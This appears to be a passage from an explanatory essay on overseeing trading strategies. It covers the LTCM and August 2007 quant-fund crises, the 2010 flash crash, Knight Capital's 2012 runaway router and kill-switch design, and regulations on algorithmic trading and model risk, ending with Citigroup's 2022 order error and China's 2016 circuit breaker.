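By Monday 21 September, LTCM was so short of cash that further losses could have made it default as early as Wednesday. A default would have stopped the fund, but not safely, because its lenders would have had to sell its collateral and replace thousands of trades at once in markets already badly short of buyers. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion in total.

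On Tuesday, four of them began to look for an alternative. On Wednesday morning, a separate group of investors offered to buy the portfolio, but the offer fell through. That evening, fourteen firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in return for 90 percent of the fund and control of its operations.

The fourteen firms paid an average of about $260 million each, while some of them stood to lose $300 million to $500 million in a default. Investing was in their interest, but none of them could have solved the problem alone. If one bank had stopped demanding cash while the others continued, the others would only have collected more. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided the meeting place and encouraged the firms to agree, but put in no money. Officials familiar with the talks called it an "honest broker", according to GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management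 and Related Events* (2000).

The new owners then wound down the positions gradually and, according to published accounts, had recovered their money, with a modest profit, by early 2000. Many of the trades that ruined LTCM thus appear to have worked for owners who could hold them longer. This suggests that the forecasts were at least partly right and that the fund failed because of how it had financed its positions.

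### Five days in August 2007

The funds that suffered in August 2007 traded shares, typically buying those of several hundred companies and shorting those of several hundred others in equal amounts, so that market-wide rises and falls would have little effect on them. In the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had record losses, and by the following week the press was reporting that they had lost between 5 and 30 percent for the month. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

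Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Lo, the economist who invented Capital Decimation Partners, also worked for a hedge fund company. Each day the strategy buys shares whose latest return was below average and shorts those whose return was above average, in proportion to the difference. If the average share rose by 1 percent, the strategy takes a short position twice as large in a share that rose by 3 percent as in one that rose by 2 percent.

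The strategy makes money because heavy buying or selling often pushes a price too far temporarily. It loses money when the pressure continues for several days, as happens when a large fund is selling off its holdings. Losses in the simulation are therefore a good sign of such sales, even though nobody could have traded the strategy at the prices the simulation assumes.

Competition had steadily reduced the strategy's average daily profit before trading costs, from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.15 percent in 2006. A fund that wanted to match its 1998 returns had to borrow more and more. A fund with a leverage of 2 in 1998 needed nearly 8 by 2006, by Khandani and Lo's measure, which adds long and short positions together.

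The table applies their simulated returns to two imaginary funds that each start the week with $100 million of capital, $400 million of long positions and $400 million of short ones. One closes all its positions at the end of Thursday 9 August, while the other keeps its positions at the same size throughout.

| August 2007 | Gain or loss | Fund that sells on 9 August | Fund that holds | Leverage of the fund that holds |
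|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +$2.0m | $102.0m | $102.0m | 7.8 |
| Tuesday 7 | −$4.6m | $97.4m | $97.4m | 8.2 |
| Wednesday 8 | −$11.3m | $86.0m | $86.0m | 9.3 |
| Thursday 9 | −$11.4m | $74.6m | $74.6m | 10.7 |
| Friday 10 | +$23.7m (holder only) | $74.6m | $98.3m | 8.1 |

Measured against the strategy's 2006 volatility, the loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations. A risk manager with a drawdown limit of 20 percent would have sold on Thursday, a day before the fund recovered almost all of its loss. The fund that held on fell again the following week, to about $91 million, but finished August at about $109 million.

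Keeping the positions required patient lenders as well as strong nerves. By Thursday evening the fund's leverage had risen to 10.7, although it had not bought anything more. If its lenders had insisted on a return to 8, it would have had to close about $200 million of its $800 million in positions at the worst prices of the week. A fund that reset its leverage to 8 every evening would have finished the week with $94.5 million.

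At three times the leverage, the strategy would not have survived long enough to recover. A fund with leverage of 24 on Monday morning would have had about $24 million left on Thursday evening, with positions worth about 100 times that. Its lenders would almost certainly have closed it before the markets opened on Friday.

### One fund's sale and the losses of the others

Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly sold off a portfolio of this kind. It may have needed cash to cover losses on American mortgages, which had nothing to do with its share trading. Closing its positions meant selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had shorted. This lowered the prices of the shares it sold and raised the prices of those it bought, which hurt every fund with similar positions.

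Many managers used the same historical data and commercial risk software, so they probably held much the same shares. After Tuesday's and Wednesday's losses, they cut their positions, by choice or because their lenders required it. Each manager had good reason to do so, but the combined cuts caused further losses on Thursday. Once the selling stopped, prices began to return to normal.

Several pieces of indirect evidence support this account. American shares rose overall on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a broad sell-off cannot explain the losses. The heaviest losses were mostly among medium-sized companies, which suit these funds best because the largest offer them little profit and the smallest are hard to trade in volume. Friday's sudden rebound also suggests a temporary shortage of buyers and sellers rather than a lasting change in the shares' value. Khandani and Lo could not tell whether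 the initial sale was forced or voluntary.

In a later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used data on individual trades and found signs that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July. They identified a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, traders who usually stood ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their money, leaving less money to absorb the sales. Khandani and Lo also tested five other ways of choosing shares and found that the disruption lasted until the end of 2007. The simulated strategy recovered in a day partly because it trades daily, so an overseer should not expect a slower strategy to recover as quickly.

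A popular strategy could suffer such losses even if it had no logic. Khandani and Lo imagine a fund that buys every share whose official identification number is odd and shorts every share whose number is even. If several large funds did this and one suddenly closed its positions, the others would lose money. The size of a sudden loss is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning behind a strategy, because it may depend mainly on who else holds the same positions.

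Khandani and Lo also reject the excuse that the strategies were sound except on 25-standard-deviation days. Such days are so improbable under the models that their occurrence means the models must have been wrong. They think the models did not account for how funds with similar positions affect one another's risk.

### Leverage, funding and crowding

The overseers of LTCM and the share funds saw much the same signal, a sudden loss far larger than the models allowed for. Many of the share funds could survive the loss without new owners, but LTCM could not. An overseer who understood none of the trades could still have examined how much each fund had borrowed, how quickly its lenders could demand cash, and how many others were likely to sell when it did.

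Leverage determines how large a loss a fund can take. A fund whose assets are 25 times its capital loses all of that capital when the assets fall 4 percent, unless it sells first. Each loss also raises leverage, so the overseer should calculate both current leverage and what it would be after several more bad days. Leverage alone does not determine whether a firm survives, though. GAO puts LTCM's ratio at 28, the same as Lehman Brothers' and below Merrill Lynch's 30 and Goldman Sachs's 34, yet all three other firms survived 1998. They had less volatile assets and more sources of income and loans.

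*Funding* determines how long a fund can wait. The overseer can ask which loans the lenders may recall at short notice, how much cash the fund could raise without selling anything, and how much more collateral it would owe if lenders returned to ordinary terms. LTCM's terms were unusually generous, so the last figure would have been alarming even in a good month.

*Crowding* is the extent to which other traders hold the same positions and are likely to sell at the same time. A fund can estimate how many days it would need to close its positions by comparing their size with the usual trading volume. Finding out what others hold is harder, but there were hints before 2007. Money in the relevant kinds of hedge fund had grown to more than $160 billion, while profits per dollar had shrunk and managers had borrowed more to make up for it.

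Crowding complicates the decision to stop. If a loss comes from other people's forced sales, the price may well recover, which is a reason to hold. But a crowded fund that needs to sell will find few buyers, which is a reason to reduce its positions before trouble starts. How easily others can value the positions also matters. Khandani and Lo think the share funds recovered quickly because shares trade on exchanges where everyone can see the prices. They think the losses would have been larger and the recovery much slower with privately traded contracts, of which LTCM had many.

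### Is this only hindsight?

Warning signs are easy to find after a fund has failed, but Khandani and Lo write that few people realised how crowded these strategies had become before 6 August 2007. When they ran their simulated strategy on August and September 1998, LTCM's collapse had almost no effect on it. An overseer with a complete record of that crisis would therefore have concluded that trouble in the bond market was harmless to share funds.

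An overseer also cannot learn from these two cases what level of leverage is too high. LTCM is famous because it failed, and there are no official inquiries into funds that borrowed as heavily and survived.

The objection is weaker for leverage and funding, because the facts were available at the time. LTCM's managers knew at the end of 1997 that they were returning more than a third of the capital while keeping the positions. Lenders knew they had waived initial margin, and the balance sheets they received showed heavy borrowing. LTCM was the most highly leveraged large hedge fund that reported to the futures regulator, with nearly four times the assets of the next largest. LTCM kept its full positions in each market secret, but an overseer with the authority to ask for them would not have needed to understand why LTCM had chosen them.

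Hindsight is a bigger problem when judging those who sold in August 2007. On Thursday evening, a risk manager could see that the fund had lost money on Tuesday and Wednesday while the market rose, and might have heard that similar funds were losing too. Both facts suggested that someone else was being forced to sell, but neither showed that the selling was over, so those who held on and recovered on Friday were partly lucky.

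The risk manager could still have calculated what would happen if the losses continued. Another three days like the last three would have reduced the fund in the table to about $47 million and raised its leverage to 17. The fund could wait if its lenders had firmly committed to lend at that level. Otherwise, it was safer to sell part of the portfolio that evening, even if that meant missing a recovery, than to let the lenders decide when the fund had to sell.

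## Kill switches in use: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

A risk manager in August 2007 had a whole evening to decide whether to sell. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, futures on American shares fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. They stopped falling after an automatic pause of five seconds. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares in about 45 minutes. The system that failed had no automatic halt, so Knight's staff tried to repair it while it was still trading.

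### A program that sold faster as trading increased

The main account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its summary, much of which concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Each contract was then worth about $55,000.

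Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* names the company as Waddell & Reed.

The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using some manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time. This time it used a single program, which was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The program finished in about 20 minutes.

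An instruction like this treats heavy trading as a sign that the market can absorb more sales. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is 1,800. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts around twice as fast, volume doubles and the target rises to 3,600, even though no new buyer has appeared.

Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

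### Why a five-second pause could help

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic paused trading in the E-Mini. Stop Logic is a circuit breaker for a single product, designed for cascades of stop-loss orders like those Osler found in currency markets. If carrying out the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a set range, the exchange's computers halt trading for a few seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

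Five seconds is too short for a meeting or even a telephone call, but it was long for that market, where traders were exchanging roughly 20,000 contracts every five seconds. When the pause began, buyers had standing orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts. If new sell orders had exceeded new buy orders by just 200 contracts a second, those standing orders would have run out in about five seconds.

During a pause, traders can still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange does not match them. A new buy order therefore stays in place instead of being filled immediately by sellers, and other buyers can see that someone else wants to buy. According to *Flash Crash report released*, selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five seconds. The pause also interrupted the rapid resale of the same contracts, which had kept volume high and kept the fund's program selling.

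Buyers might have returned at such low prices even without the pause, so one success doesn't prove that it caused the recovery. The circumstances were also favourable, because no new disaster had caused the last few minutes of the fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, in a futures trade publication, reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. If a bank has just failed, for example, buyers may still want to pay less after a five-second pause.

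### Disputed causes

The regulators' final report gives the fund's sale a leading part in the crash. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, their preliminary report had allowed that the fall in the futures might have been a result of the turmoil rather than its trigger.

The figures in the final report also indicate that the size of the order cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers. By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the 80,000 sold by investors with lasting reasons to sell. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, faster than before, while prices were rising sharply.

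Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., these traders reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts, far fewer than the fund sold. They probably contributed more by inflating the trading volume, to which the fund's program responded. In 2015, American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. His orders may have discouraged buyers, but it is hard to say how much of the fall they caused.

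The exchange's Stop Logic worked regardless of which explanation was right. It used only the price and the orders waiting in the exchange's own system, so it could act long before the regulators published their explanation almost five months later. It also worked without switching off the fund's program, which carried on selling when the market reopened.

### Many firms stopping at once

A separate crisis in individual shares began about when the futures recovered. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after unusual price movements so that people could assess the situation before trading resumed.

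The firms told regulators in interviews that those people then had to consider whether the prices they saw were errors, how much money they had lost, and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

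Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they left the market with too few buyers. Private investors' stop-loss orders made this worse. An ordinary stop-loss order becomes an instruction to sell at whatever price is available once the share price falls to a chosen level. For some shares, the only bids left were *stub quotes*, extremely low prices that dealers post to meet a formal duty to quote, without expecting anyone to trade at them. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for one cent. An investor who had set a stop at $38 on a $40 share, hoping to limit the loss to 5 percent, could lose nearly the full $40.

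Pauses on a single exchange had a similar weakness. When the New York Stock Exchange briefly interrupted automatic trading in many individual shares that afternoon, traders could send their orders to other exchanges, where there were even fewer buyers. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers that halt trading in a share on every American exchange at once (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

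### Cancelling trades afterwards

Most shares were back at reasonable prices by 3:00 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made after 2:40 p.m. at a price at least 60 percent away from the security's 2:40 price. They canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. This was possible because traders did not exchange shares and money until days after a trade.

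Any such threshold produces arbitrary results. If a share was worth $40 at 2:40 p.m., the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15.90 but let one at $16.10 stand, so whoever sold at $16.10 lost almost $24 a share.

The prospect of cancellation can also drive away the buyers a falling market needs. Suppose a dealer buys a share at $15 and sells it at $30. The exchanges cancel the purchase but not the sale, so the dealer owes a share and has to buy one for $40. The dealer has lost $10 on a trade that seemed to make $15. Firms told the regulators that they weighed this risk, among other things, while their systems were paused. A rule fixing the cancellation threshold in advance would at least have let them calculate the risk.

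### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, trading for itself and its customers, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost control of its order router, a program that divides each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, describes the failure in detail. Knight admitted the findings on the SEC's jurisdiction but neither admitted nor denied the rest.

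The fault came from an old function called Power Peg. When a customer wanted 1,000 shares, Power Peg sent out small orders, and a counter stopped it once it had bought 1,000. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders even after it had bought all the shares the customer wanted.

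In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to handle a type of order that the New York Stock Exchange was about to introduce. The code reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg. This would have been harmless if Knight had replaced the old code everywhere, but a technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the old code.

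From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them, though staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, totalling 397 million shares in 154 companies.

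### A repair that spread the fault

Senior staff could see when the market opened that large positions were building. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so it relied mainly on its technology team to find the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it.

The team removed the new code from those seven servers, a common and often sensible response when a system fails just after an update. But that code was the only thing preventing the servers from running Power Peg. Without it, they also began to misread the marker, and more customer orders set off the fault.

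The mistake shows the danger of waiting for a diagnosis before stopping a system. The team could see what the router was doing but misunderstood why. If Knight had disconnected the router before anyone tried to repair it, the misunderstanding would have delayed the repair without adding to the losses. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

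### Limits that did not stop any orders

Knight did have a limit that could have served as a trigger. The unexplained trades went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which was supposed to hold positions of no more than $2 million. By the end, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some shares and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. Together, these averaged almost $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. The pace was probably slower before the failed repair, but the account must still have passed its limit very quickly.

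The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to the router. The screen that staff used to monitor positions sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind during heavy trading, when staff most needed accurate figures. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, which made it harder to tell where new ones were coming from.

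Knight also had no firm-wide limit that would automatically block orders when its positions became too large for its capital. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these did not count unfilled orders. A firm with a $100 million limit of this kind, $90 million of positions and $50 million of unfilled orders is within the limit until the orders go through, and by then it is too late to cancel them.

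Knight had the technical ability to build an automatic halt, since it already had one that shut down certain strategies in one trading group when their losses passed a limit. It had not given the router the same protection, perhaps because the router was supposed to carry out other people's decisions and not create risks itself.

Knight had also missed a chance to find the weakness less than a year earlier. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster recovery test, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check for leftover test data, but did not ask whether another system might send orders by mistake. The incident was a partial rehearsal for 1 August, but it gave staff no practice in stopping a runaway router.

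### Choosing the trigger

A kill switch needs a trigger that works before anyone has diagnosed the fault, authority to act on that trigger, and a safe state to put the system in. Stop Logic had such a trigger in 2010, and the exchange had already authorised its computers to act on it. At Knight, people had to decide how to respond without understanding what the router was doing.

The trigger should depend on a measurement that is easy to make and clearly shows an error when it passes the limit. The SEC gives the example of comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. If a customer has asked for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further order is an error. A program can check this without any information about Power Peg, servers or markers. The check should run separately from the router, so that one fault cannot disable both.

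Slow strategies rarely offer such a clear trigger. A firm that has to rely on losses or position size instead must accept some false alarms.

False alarms can be cheap for a fast system. Suppose disconnecting the router for ten minutes would have cost Knight $2 million in lost business. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute of the fault, so ten more minutes of trading with a real fault would have cost about $100 million. Disconnecting would therefore have been worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was more than about 2 percent. A pension fund that dismisses a good manager cannot bring the manager back ten minutes later, so it needs much stronger evidence.

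Even so, a trigger can be too sensitive. Staff who receive dozens of warnings every morning will stop reading them, and in 2010 many firms paused trading as a precaution, which took buyers out of the market.

### Who should have the authority

An exchange can stop trading in a product for everyone at once, which no single firm can do, and no commander can impose such a pause on an enemy. But an exchange's circuit breaker responds to price moves, not to the size of one firm's total position. Knight's errors were spread over 154 companies. In 37 of them, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, but a typical share moved much less. A circuit breaker set at 10 percent would not have stopped the router from trading most of them, so Knight needed its own limit on its total position.

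When speed matters, it is safest to give a program the authority to halt a system. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's reading of the case, lists among its lessons a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally. People can still decide when to restart it, because that decision can wait.

If a person has the authority to use the kill switch, the firm should decide in advance who that is and what evidence is enough. A technician who has to prove that the router is faulty before disconnecting a major broker from the market will look for the cause first. Regular practice would help, since the person must know which connection to cut and be confident that nobody will punish a reasonable false alarm.

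### The positions that remained

Knight was still exposed after the router stopped. It owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others, which it had sold without owning or borrowing. Because the two sides were nearly equal, a rise or fall in the whole market would have cost it relatively little. The prices of the individual shares were a much greater risk. Knight's buying had tended to push prices up and its selling to push them down, so it stood to lose on both sides as prices returned to normal.

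A 1 percent loss on each side would have cost Knight about $67 million. Its final loss was about 7 percent of the combined positions. Knight could either close the positions quickly, trading large amounts at poor prices, or wait and carry a risk far too large for its capital. LTCM had faced the same choice on a larger scale. The exchanges offered little relief, since according to press reports they cancelled trades in only six of the stocks.

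The loss left Knight with less capital than regulators require, and in July 2013 it merged with another trading firm. That October, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the loss.

A firm can also prepare for this part of a stop by deciding beforehand who will take over the positions, which to close first, and how much it is willing to pay to get rid of them. The most useful preparation is an early trigger, because it leaves less to sell. If an automatic limit had stopped Knight's router at $100 million of unwanted positions, a 7 percent loss would have been $7 million, about what the firm had lost and survived in October 2011.

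## What regulators require of strategies they do not inspect

When Knight Capital's router failed in 2012, American law already required the firm to have an automatic limit on its exposure. The SEC had adopted that rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Regulators elsewhere have since written their own rules for automated trading. These rules govern which orders a strategy may send, how much exposure it may build up and who must be able to stop it, but few of them address whether the strategy makes sense.

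### Orders that never reach the market

By 2010, many American brokers let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's own identification code. In *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the SEC expressed concern that some brokers did not control the resulting risks properly. A fault in a customer's program could leave the broker with trades it could not pay for.

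The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* makes the broker responsible for controlling orders sent through its market access. The broker must set credit and capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself, and reject any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. If a customer with a $50 million limit has used $40 million and sends an order for another $15 million, the broker's software rejects it, whether the order came from an excellent forecast or a programming error.

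The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer cannot raise them or switch them off. The broker may hand some of the other checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Because the software checks each order before it reaches the exchange, nobody has to notice a problem or decide what to do about it. But the rule does not require a kill switch for orders that have already gone out. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage regulator FINRA, includes a question for firms about controls such as kill switches for algorithms that malfunction.

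### Testing and kill switches in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, covers much more of what happens inside a trading firm. It is part of MiFID II, the EU's main body of law on securities markets. Before an algorithm trades, the firm must test it separately from live systems. The tests should ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets and that the firm can switch it off when necessary, but the firm doesn't have to show that the algorithm will make money.

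A person chosen by senior management then authorises the launch. Before the launch, the firm must cap the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the size and number of its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses, though the firm decides how tight the caps are. Man Group similarly introduced its black-box system with a small sum.

Once a year, the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. That may not be enough in a crisis. In the flash crash, some firms that went back to trading by hand faced almost ten times the usual volume.

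While the algorithm is running, software must block orders with unusual prices or sizes and limit the number of messages the algorithm sends. Orders count towards the limits as soon as they go out, whereas some of Knight's limits did not count unfilled orders. The firm also needs a *throttle*, which disables the system after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times. Only a designated member of staff can switch the system back on. A well-chosen throttle could have stopped Knight's router even if nobody knew why it kept sending orders.

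RTS 6 also requires firms to have what it calls kill functionality, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange they use. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one strategy and leave the rest running.

The traders in charge of the algorithm must watch its trading live, and so must risk staff who do not report to them. Compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does at any time. In the UK, the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects firms to decide who owns the kill-switch controls (PRA, 2018).

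Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but people only have to act "as soon as possible". At Knight's average pace of almost $2.5 million a second, its positions would have grown by about $12 million in five seconds, and by about $150 million more during a minute of discussion. The automatic limits therefore matter more than the alerts when a fault develops that fast.

If the firm fails to act, the exchange can intervene. The rules for trading venues in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook require an exchange to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unfilled orders. The exchange can suspend access on its own initiative or at the request of the regulator, the member itself or others.

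RTS 6 requires a firm to have a continuity plan and test it every year. The plan must cover how the firm will manage the positions that remain after a stop and how it will shut down without disrupting the market. The regulation does not specify how quickly the firm should close those positions or how much it may lose in doing so.

### Strategies that stay within every limit

A strategy can lose a lot of money without breaking any of these rules. If a fund has a position limit of $10 million and its strategy loses an average of $40,000 a day, it will lose $10 million in 250 trading days, even though every order may have had a sensible price and size. The firm's own risk limits might catch the losses, but the overseer still has the difficult task of deciding whether the strategy is unlucky or broken.

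The slowest strategies also receive the least testing. RTS 6 exempts programs that only decide what to buy and leave people to place the orders by hand. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, confirms that a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. But if a computer has set an order's price, timing or quantity, the firm is trading algorithmically and the rules apply, even when a trader approves every order.

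This division makes sense for a regulator whose main concern is orderly markets, because people placing orders by hand are unlikely to flood an exchange. It does much less for an investor whose money is invested according to a monthly list of shares that nobody can explain.

### Bank models and the people who challenge them

Banks use models to price loans, estimate losses and calculate how much capital they need. Regulators do expect someone to examine the logic of these models, but they leave most of that work to the bank.

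From 2011, the main US guidance on model risk was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of its central ideas is *effective challenge*, which means that objective experts criticise a model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

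The experts examine the model's assumptions and data and compare its output with what later happened. If its theory is hard to evaluate, they can measure how strongly each input affects the output, or compare the model with others. When results keep falling outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before anyone has validated it, if the bank limits its use or monitors it more closely.

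The guidance does not name anyone who must be able to switch off a model, and it sets no deadline for doing so. It is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, and agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions on its own. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to cover, and leave banks to choose suitable controls. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information about such models, which could lead to further measures.

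British expectations are more demanding. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate required capital. Validators must be independent of a model's developers and able to take their concerns to the board. The PRA also observes that model-risk staff are more effective if they have the authority to restrict a model's use. It expects validators to report problems promptly, but sets no deadline.

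The PRA treats a model as riskier if it is hard to explain in plain terms or its output is hard to predict. It also expects banks to retest models that adjust themselves, even when each change is small. If a model increases the weight of one input by 0.5 percent every night, no single change looks important, but after 250 nights the weight is about three and a half times as large. The bank should compare the old and new versions' outputs with actual outcomes, which it can do without knowing why the model changed.

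### India's black-box category

In a February 2025 circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors, India's securities regulator, SEBI, distinguishes *white-box* algorithms, whose logic is disclosed and replicable, from *black-box* algorithms, whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. A company that offers a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the company must re-register the algorithm and write a new report.

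SEBI also requires every algorithmic order to carry an identifier issued by the exchange, and the exchange must be able to stop a particular algorithm's orders with a kill switch. The exchange can therefore stop one black-box product without cutting off every customer of the broker that offers it.

The definition depends on what the user knows, so it fits secret strategies better than ones that nobody can explain. The owner of a secret strategy can write a report on its logic, whereas the owner of a machine-learning system like Man Group's could describe the training data and test results but might not be able to explain a particular trade.

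Registering each change of logic is also awkward for a strategy that rewrites itself. If a model retrains every night and each retraining counts as a change, its owner would have to register it about 250 times a year. If retraining does not count, the strategy may eventually have little in common with the one described in the report. The PRA's approach of testing the accumulated change avoids both problems, but somebody still has to decide how much change is too much. ESMA suggests that firms consider a new test whenever they retrain a machine-learning component.

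### Citigroup's 711 warnings

These controls failed at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the amount in the wrong field and created one worth $444 billion. The controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices in several countries briefly fell sharply. In 2024 the FCA and the PRA fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

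The controls stopped 57 percent of the mistaken order but let through an amount more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. A pop-up window had also shown the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. British regulators found that the firm lacked some of the controls that would have rejected the order outright, and that its live monitoring was too slow to deal with the alerts.

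Regulators distinguish *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, from *soft blocks*, which only give a warning. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory under RTS 6. A trader should not be able to get past one by changing the limit or splitting the order, and the limit should change only through a review that involves risk and compliance staff. Soft blocks are optional, but ESMA recommends requiring traders to take a deliberate step to dismiss them, such as entering the order again.

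ESMA wants limits on the whole order as well as on each portion. If an algorithm splits a $189 billion order into portions of $1 million, all 189,000 of them will pass a limit of $5 million per portion. A limit on the whole order would block it before the algorithm sent any portion.

This advice comes from a review of trading controls that ESMA and national regulators carried out in 2024, prompted by the Nordic flash crash of 2022. Most firms had controls, but their practices varied and were not always robust. In the United States, FINRA has found similar weaknesses. Some firms set limits at levels unsuited to their business, exempted certain types of order, or had no procedure to ensure that temporary increases ended. Some let an exchange or a software supplier set the limits for them. FINRA recommends that firms test whether hard blocks trigger, as well as review the limits.

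Neither regulator gives figures on how common these failures are. Their reviews also don't show how many disasters the controls have prevented, because the news seldom covers orders that brokers reject.

### Circuit breakers in China and America

Market-wide pauses are easier to study because everyone can see them. China introduced a circuit breaker in early January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended trading for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day.

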